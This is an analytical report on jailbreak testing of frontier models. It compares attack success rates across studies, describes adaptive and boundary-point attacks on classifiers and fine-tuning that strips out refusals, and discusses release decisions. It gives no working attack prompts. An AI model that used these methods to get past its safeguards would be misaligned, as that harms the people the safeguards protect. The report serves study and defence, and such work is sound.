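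The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is firmer, because both faced the same attacker and Fable 5 did better however strictly Franco counted. The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends on how many of the five judges' votes are required. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the weakest of the three.

The average also doesn't show that attacks became less successful for some kinds of misuse and more successful for others. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the tree search's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the persuasion attack's success rate on requests about crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. On cyberattack requests, the two attacks together succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. A company that chose the model with the best average could therefore get a worse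 one for the misuse that concerns it most. Jailbreak results also don't apply to prompt injection, where Fable 5.1 did very well on Anthropic's fixed set of attacks.

### Why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak

Across all his attacks, Franco recorded 620 harmful replies from Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model. The two tests measured different things. Franco counted each harmful reply separately, and his tree search wrote a new prompt for each request. FAR.AI looked for one method that works on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain. A method that worked on 10% of requests would add hundreds of successes to Franco's total but wouldn't qualify as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's threshold.

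The two studies also used different attacks. About 92% of the successes against Fable 5 came from Franco's two adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt based on the model's replies. FAR.AI excluded attacks of this kind. Franco's fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, produced only 17 harmful replies in 46,956 attempts, which is consistent with FAR.AI's result. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, the topics developers guard most heavily, while Franco's requests also covered misinformation, insults and bad financial advice. On cyberattacks, which both studies tested, Franco's attacks almost never worked against Fable 5.

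AISI's testing is more demanding than either study's, because its testers are human experts who adapt their attacks and look for one they can reuse. Timm and colleagues also left out boundary point jailbreaking, an automated adaptive attack that Davies and others published in 2026, although they note that such methods can work where static attacks no longer do. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,500 static variants is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

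### Results from late 2026

By December 2026, several organisations were publishing regular comparisons of new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse, which use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. The table covers three models from the newest reports and gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each.

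| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates can't show whether OpenAI's models have become less robust since July, when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's test would not have counted an attack that succeeds only a few times in a hundred.

Gray Swan also held a public competition from 16 to 27 November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, nearly a 40-fold difference between models available in the same month. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, so the average rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

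The company Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. Because the index counts harmless requests, a model can't get the top score by refusing everything, a concern given how often Fable 5 didn't reply in Franco's test.

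But an index of this kind measures helpfulness as well as robustness. Suppose refusals count for 60% and helpful answers for 40%. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 87.4. A model that reaches 95% on both measures scores 95, although it answers five times as many harmful requests. The second may well be the better product for most companies, but someone worried about weapons would need to see the refusal rate separately.

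### Open-weight models

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any safeguards those include, and open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. The comparison is uneven, but it reflects what an attacker can do. The operator of a hosted model can run a classifier on every request, but someone who downloads a model can leave it out.

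Users can also remove a model's learned refusals, and AISI says that basic techniques do this cheaply. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1 without reducing the quality of its answers. The same kind of attack worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune. Those companies could restrict or stop offering fine-tuning, but nobody can withdraw or patch the copies of an open model.

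Safety testers now rely on such models themselves. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of its harmful test requests, and the attacker models in Franco's tests were open models that don't refuse requests. An attacker can use the same tools against closed models.

Open-weight models still differ in how they behave before anyone modifies them. On 3 December 2026, the testing company Arena published a ranking of 15 of them, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests about cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times in a sandbox without internet access. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%.

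The average model complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. If every request had the same 15% chance of compliance in each run, that figure would be about 56%, so the models must comply with some requests nearly every time and almost never with others. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports wide differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

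Arena's results are useful to a company choosing a model for honest employees who might occasionally ask for something dangerous. They are little help in judging the risk from a determined attacker, who would remove the model's refusals first. That risk depends on how capable the model is. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

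Strong safeguards on a closed model therefore mainly give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". For open models, AISI sees early promise in removing harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous ability. It remains unclear how well this works or how much useful knowledge the model would lose.

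### When to test again

Testers should test every new model version, even if the developer presents it as a minor update. The DeepSeek result suggests starting with the attacks that broke the previous version, since these take only minutes to repeat. Franco's results show why testers should report each kind of harm separately and use the same attackers and judges for both versions. If a better attacker has become available, they should run it on the old version too.

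A developer can also change a safeguard without changing the model's name. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to block far fewer queries. The retrained classifier may still stop every attack that FAR.AI tried, but the July test didn't cover it. Adding a safeguard can also cause problems, as Anthropic's cyberattack classifier did in the prompt-injection test for coding. Testers should therefore attack the whole system after each change, not only the part that changed.

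New tools change what an attacker can achieve and may also change how readily the model complies. In Arena's test, models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused but had already used a tool. Grading only the final answer would count those cases as safe. A result from plain conversations, such as FAR.AI's, therefore shouldn't replace a test of the same model as an agent.

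A new model ability can make an old test result inadequate even if the attack success rate stays the same. If each successful attack does more harm and the tolerable success rate therefore falls by a factor of ten, testers need about ten times as many attempts to check that the model meets it. A thousand attempts with no successes suggest a rate below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% requires about 10,000 attempts with no successes.

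Developers should test every model still in use when a new attack is published, because publication can turn hours of expert work into minutes. They can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but as AI Frontiers points out, researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A developer may first learn of an attack on social media, where attackers can read about it too. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks with criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft scale (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Such a rating could help developers decide which attacks to test first. Developers should also run new tests when a much stronger open model is released, as Panfilov and colleagues advise.

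Testing this often is affordable if most of it is automated. At about $3.65 per variant, FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 would have cost roughly $3,650. A developer could run such a search after every change, and bring in human experts for major releases and new abilities. Automated tests might also have caught the apparent weakness in Fable 5.1, because the persuasion attack needs only one rewording and no feedback from the model.

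## Release decisions that depend on robustness

Anthropic and OpenAI decide how robust a model must be before public release by considering what it could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. Regular testing can measure a model's robustness but doesn't set this requirement. As models became more dangerous if misused, both companies began restricting some abilities to approved users. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped general releases of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) until its safeguards improve.

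### From a model's abilities to the test it must pass

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The developer measures what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, since that is roughly what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker.
2. It estimates how much more harm someone could do with those abilities than with the tools they already have.
3. It decides which attackers the safeguards must stop. Stopping casual users may be enough if a success does little harm. If a success could help kill thousands of people, the safeguards also have to stop patient attackers with money and skill.
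4. It chooses testers with at least as much skill, time and knowledge of the system as those attackers would have.

Suppose one model can write a convincing scam email, its successor can break into company networks, and both refuse every prompt in a published set of jailbreaks. That result may be enough to release the first model. Before releasing the second, the developer needs experts to spend weeks attacking it and adapting their attacks, even if both models have the same safeguards.

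The estimate of harm takes the most judgement, because a test can show that a model finds software flaws but not how many people would use them to steal. The requirement can also fall over time, because the estimate depends on what else is available. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models can't find it, so the list of blocked tasks should shrink as competitors catch up. Anthropic also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do every day, until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

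### Anthropic's decisions from 2025 to 2026

| Date | Anthropic's assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | It could no longer rule out serious help with weapons | Release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software vulnerabilities | No general release |
| June 2026 | A new model had similar abilities | Release Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to approved users with fewer |
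| November 2026 | Its classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models | Pause general release of new frontier models |

Before May 2025, Anthropic could argue that its models weren't able to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That argument doesn't depend on robustness, because a jailbreak can't extract help that the model is unable to give. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give such help, though it hadn't shown that the model could, so the case for release came to depend on the safeguards.

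The release of Fable 5 depended even more on safeguards. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, points out that Anthropic considered the version without strict safeguards too risky for the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a universal jailbreak could give any Fable user much of what Anthropic reserved for approved organisations. Two months earlier, the company had withheld Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability. It then doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, so better safeguards seem to be the main reason it could release Fable publicly.

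Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November pause in an essay. The pause lasts "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That passage gives no attack success rate or number of expert hours, so outsiders can't tell from it when the classifiers will be good enough.

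The essay also announced a training delay, which some news reports confused with the release pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the reasons for the training delay.

| | Release pause | Training delay |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic holds back | General release of new frontier models | Pretraining of its next model |
| Reason | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Time to secure the model's parameters against theft and improve alignment |
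| When it ends | When the classifiers improve | After at least six weeks, or later if progress is too slow |

Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Its policy may not have required any of these steps. In earlier versions, the company promised to halt scaling or deployment if a model approached certain dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards were ready, but it dropped that promise, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

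### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could do harm inside the company before release.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, in September 2026. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, such a model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access while it added new internal controls. The public version lacked the abilities that led to the rating, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog.

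Outside tests support the view that GPT-6 Astra was a large step up. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

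FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from mistakes. The difficulty labels are rough, since Sol did slightly better on the tasks labeled hard than on those labeled easy.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports an even sharper difference on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. Based on those 12 runs, the true success rate under the same conditions is probably at least 78%.

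The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave them a head start. The testers had also switched off the cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a jailbroken model could do but doesn't show how hard the public version is to jailbreak.

A run costs $50 in compute, which is hardly an obstacle for a criminal, so much depends on the safeguards. A universal jailbreak can make bypassing them cheap too. If one cost $20,000 to find and the attacker used it against 200 networks, it would cost only $100 per network. The provider can raise the cost per network by detecting and fixing the jailbreak before the attacker has used it that many times.

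### What a jailbroken model can still do

The harm from a jailbreak also depends on how much of its ability the jailbroken model keeps. In a study published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, four on biology and one on graduate-level science. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 hid the request and the reply in a cipher. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set, as a careful attacker would.

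They measured the loss as

relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

Losses are measured relative to a model's score without a jailbreak, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7% on average, compared with 33.1% for Haiku 4.5. One reason is that more capable models are better at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort scored better on every question set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore gain more from jailbreaking the newer model than from using the older one with no safeguards.

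The strongest attack reduced model performance the least. Boundary point jailbreaking, an automated method that AISI reported in February 2026, misleads the classifier by putting an optimised string in front of the question, which stays unchanged. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. It reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 at its highest effort by only 2%. The strings that fooled the classifier most thoroughly did not reduce performance more than the others.

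Small differences in loss greatly change how often a model finishes a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a jailbreak reduces the chance of getting each one right by the losses above. The table shows the jailbroken model's chance of finishing the task as a share of the same model's chance without a jailbreak.

| Loss per step | Completed tasks, relative to no jailbreak |
|---|---|
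| 33.1% (Haiku 4.5, average jailbreak) | 1.8% |
| 7.7% (Opus 4.6, average jailbreak) | 45% |
| 2% (Opus 4.6, boundary point jailbreaking) | 82% |

If harm is proportional to the number of completed tasks, reducing the loss from 33.1% to 7.7% makes each successful jailbreak about 25 times as harmful. The tolerable success rate then falls to 1/25 of its earlier value, before accounting for the newer model's greater ability.

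The real increase may be smaller. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the biology questions that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance on long practical tasks, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

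### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5's withdrawal was temporary.

The government didn't publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths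 About AI Governance* mentions other theories, including the company's long-running dispute with the administration. Weak safeguards are therefore the best-supported explanation, though not an officially documented one.

Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic considered it minor and said that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique.

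### What public rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to release them only if they judge the severe risks acceptable. It asks that safeguards be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and that developers consider how attackers might get around a safeguard and whether it will become less effective over time. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of these models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement with fines since August 2026.

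Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model and updates it if something seriously undermines the case for release. Examples include further training, new tools, more compute per answer, a serious incident or better testing methods. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Jailbreaks can become public overnight, so the duty to respond to changes matters more than the six-month limit. The code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

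American rules focus on the period before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary review and ruled out compulsory licensing. Under the order, the government can examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

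In September 2026, AI companies signed more voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators to work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement establishes who will check the safeguards but doesn't specify how robust they must be.

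Anthropic made a more specific promise about re-assessment after the June order. It said it would give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and let the government test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response.

### Whether release should wait

Two days before the June order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if models don't meet high standards. But when the government reversed one of Anthropic's releases, the company objected that a narrow jailbreak was not enough reason. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

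A commenter on the LessWrong post *American government takes down Claude Fable* thought that Anthropic hadn't shown its safeguards to be reliable enough, and hoped that companies would have to prove their models safe in future. AISI had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, so waiting for a model that nobody can jailbreak would mean waiting indefinitely. The remaining disagreement is over how broad, easy and lasting a jailbreak must be to justify holding a model back.

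Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough to release. He wants governments to have the power to block releases, but expects their judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research than let them proceed whenever they present enough evidence of safety. However, his main worry is losing control of future AI systems, and limiting research compute would do little to prevent misuse of existing models.

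A developer can also release a model with a whole field blocked, as Anthropic did with biology in Fable 5. Before relaxing those blocks, Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful material. Most customers could use the model in the meantime, and the delay mainly affected biologists.

### Whether restricted access is a fair substitute

Giving a model only to approved users reduces the need for robustness, because vetting keeps strangers from opening an account and looking for jailbreaks. But an approved user can still misuse the model or have their password stolen. Suppose 150 organisations have 20 users each, and each user has a 0.1% chance per year of either happening. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 95%, so approved accounts still need monitoring. Vetting users also doesn't prevent prompt injection, which comes from outsiders.

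The best argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders a head start. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government eased its June order, Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They could find and fix flaws in important systems before attackers had a similar tool. A head start helps less in biology, because protecting people from a biological threat takes longer than patching software.

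Approval can also be unfair, since a small company or a foreign researcher may need protection as much as a large American organisation. "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use", Qiaeru complains. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the model will be used for defence. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. Restricted access is easier to defend if it is temporary and its criteria are published.

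### Whether one developer's restraint helps

Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a less guarded one, so the benefit depends on how far the model is ahead of the alternatives. For cyberattacks, that lead can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but its successor did every time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American closed models, according to *Updates on AISI's work*.

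Critics still think a pause by one company has little effect. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which affects who can use abilities that already exist.

A pause may also influence other companies. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that people who think a pause would only help less careful rivals ignore many of its other possible effects. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies often take an interest in it. His evidence is anecdotal, and a practice that helps with recruitment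 is much easier to copy than one that delays a product.

Even if no rival does the same, delaying a release helps if defenders use the time to fix their systems. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).
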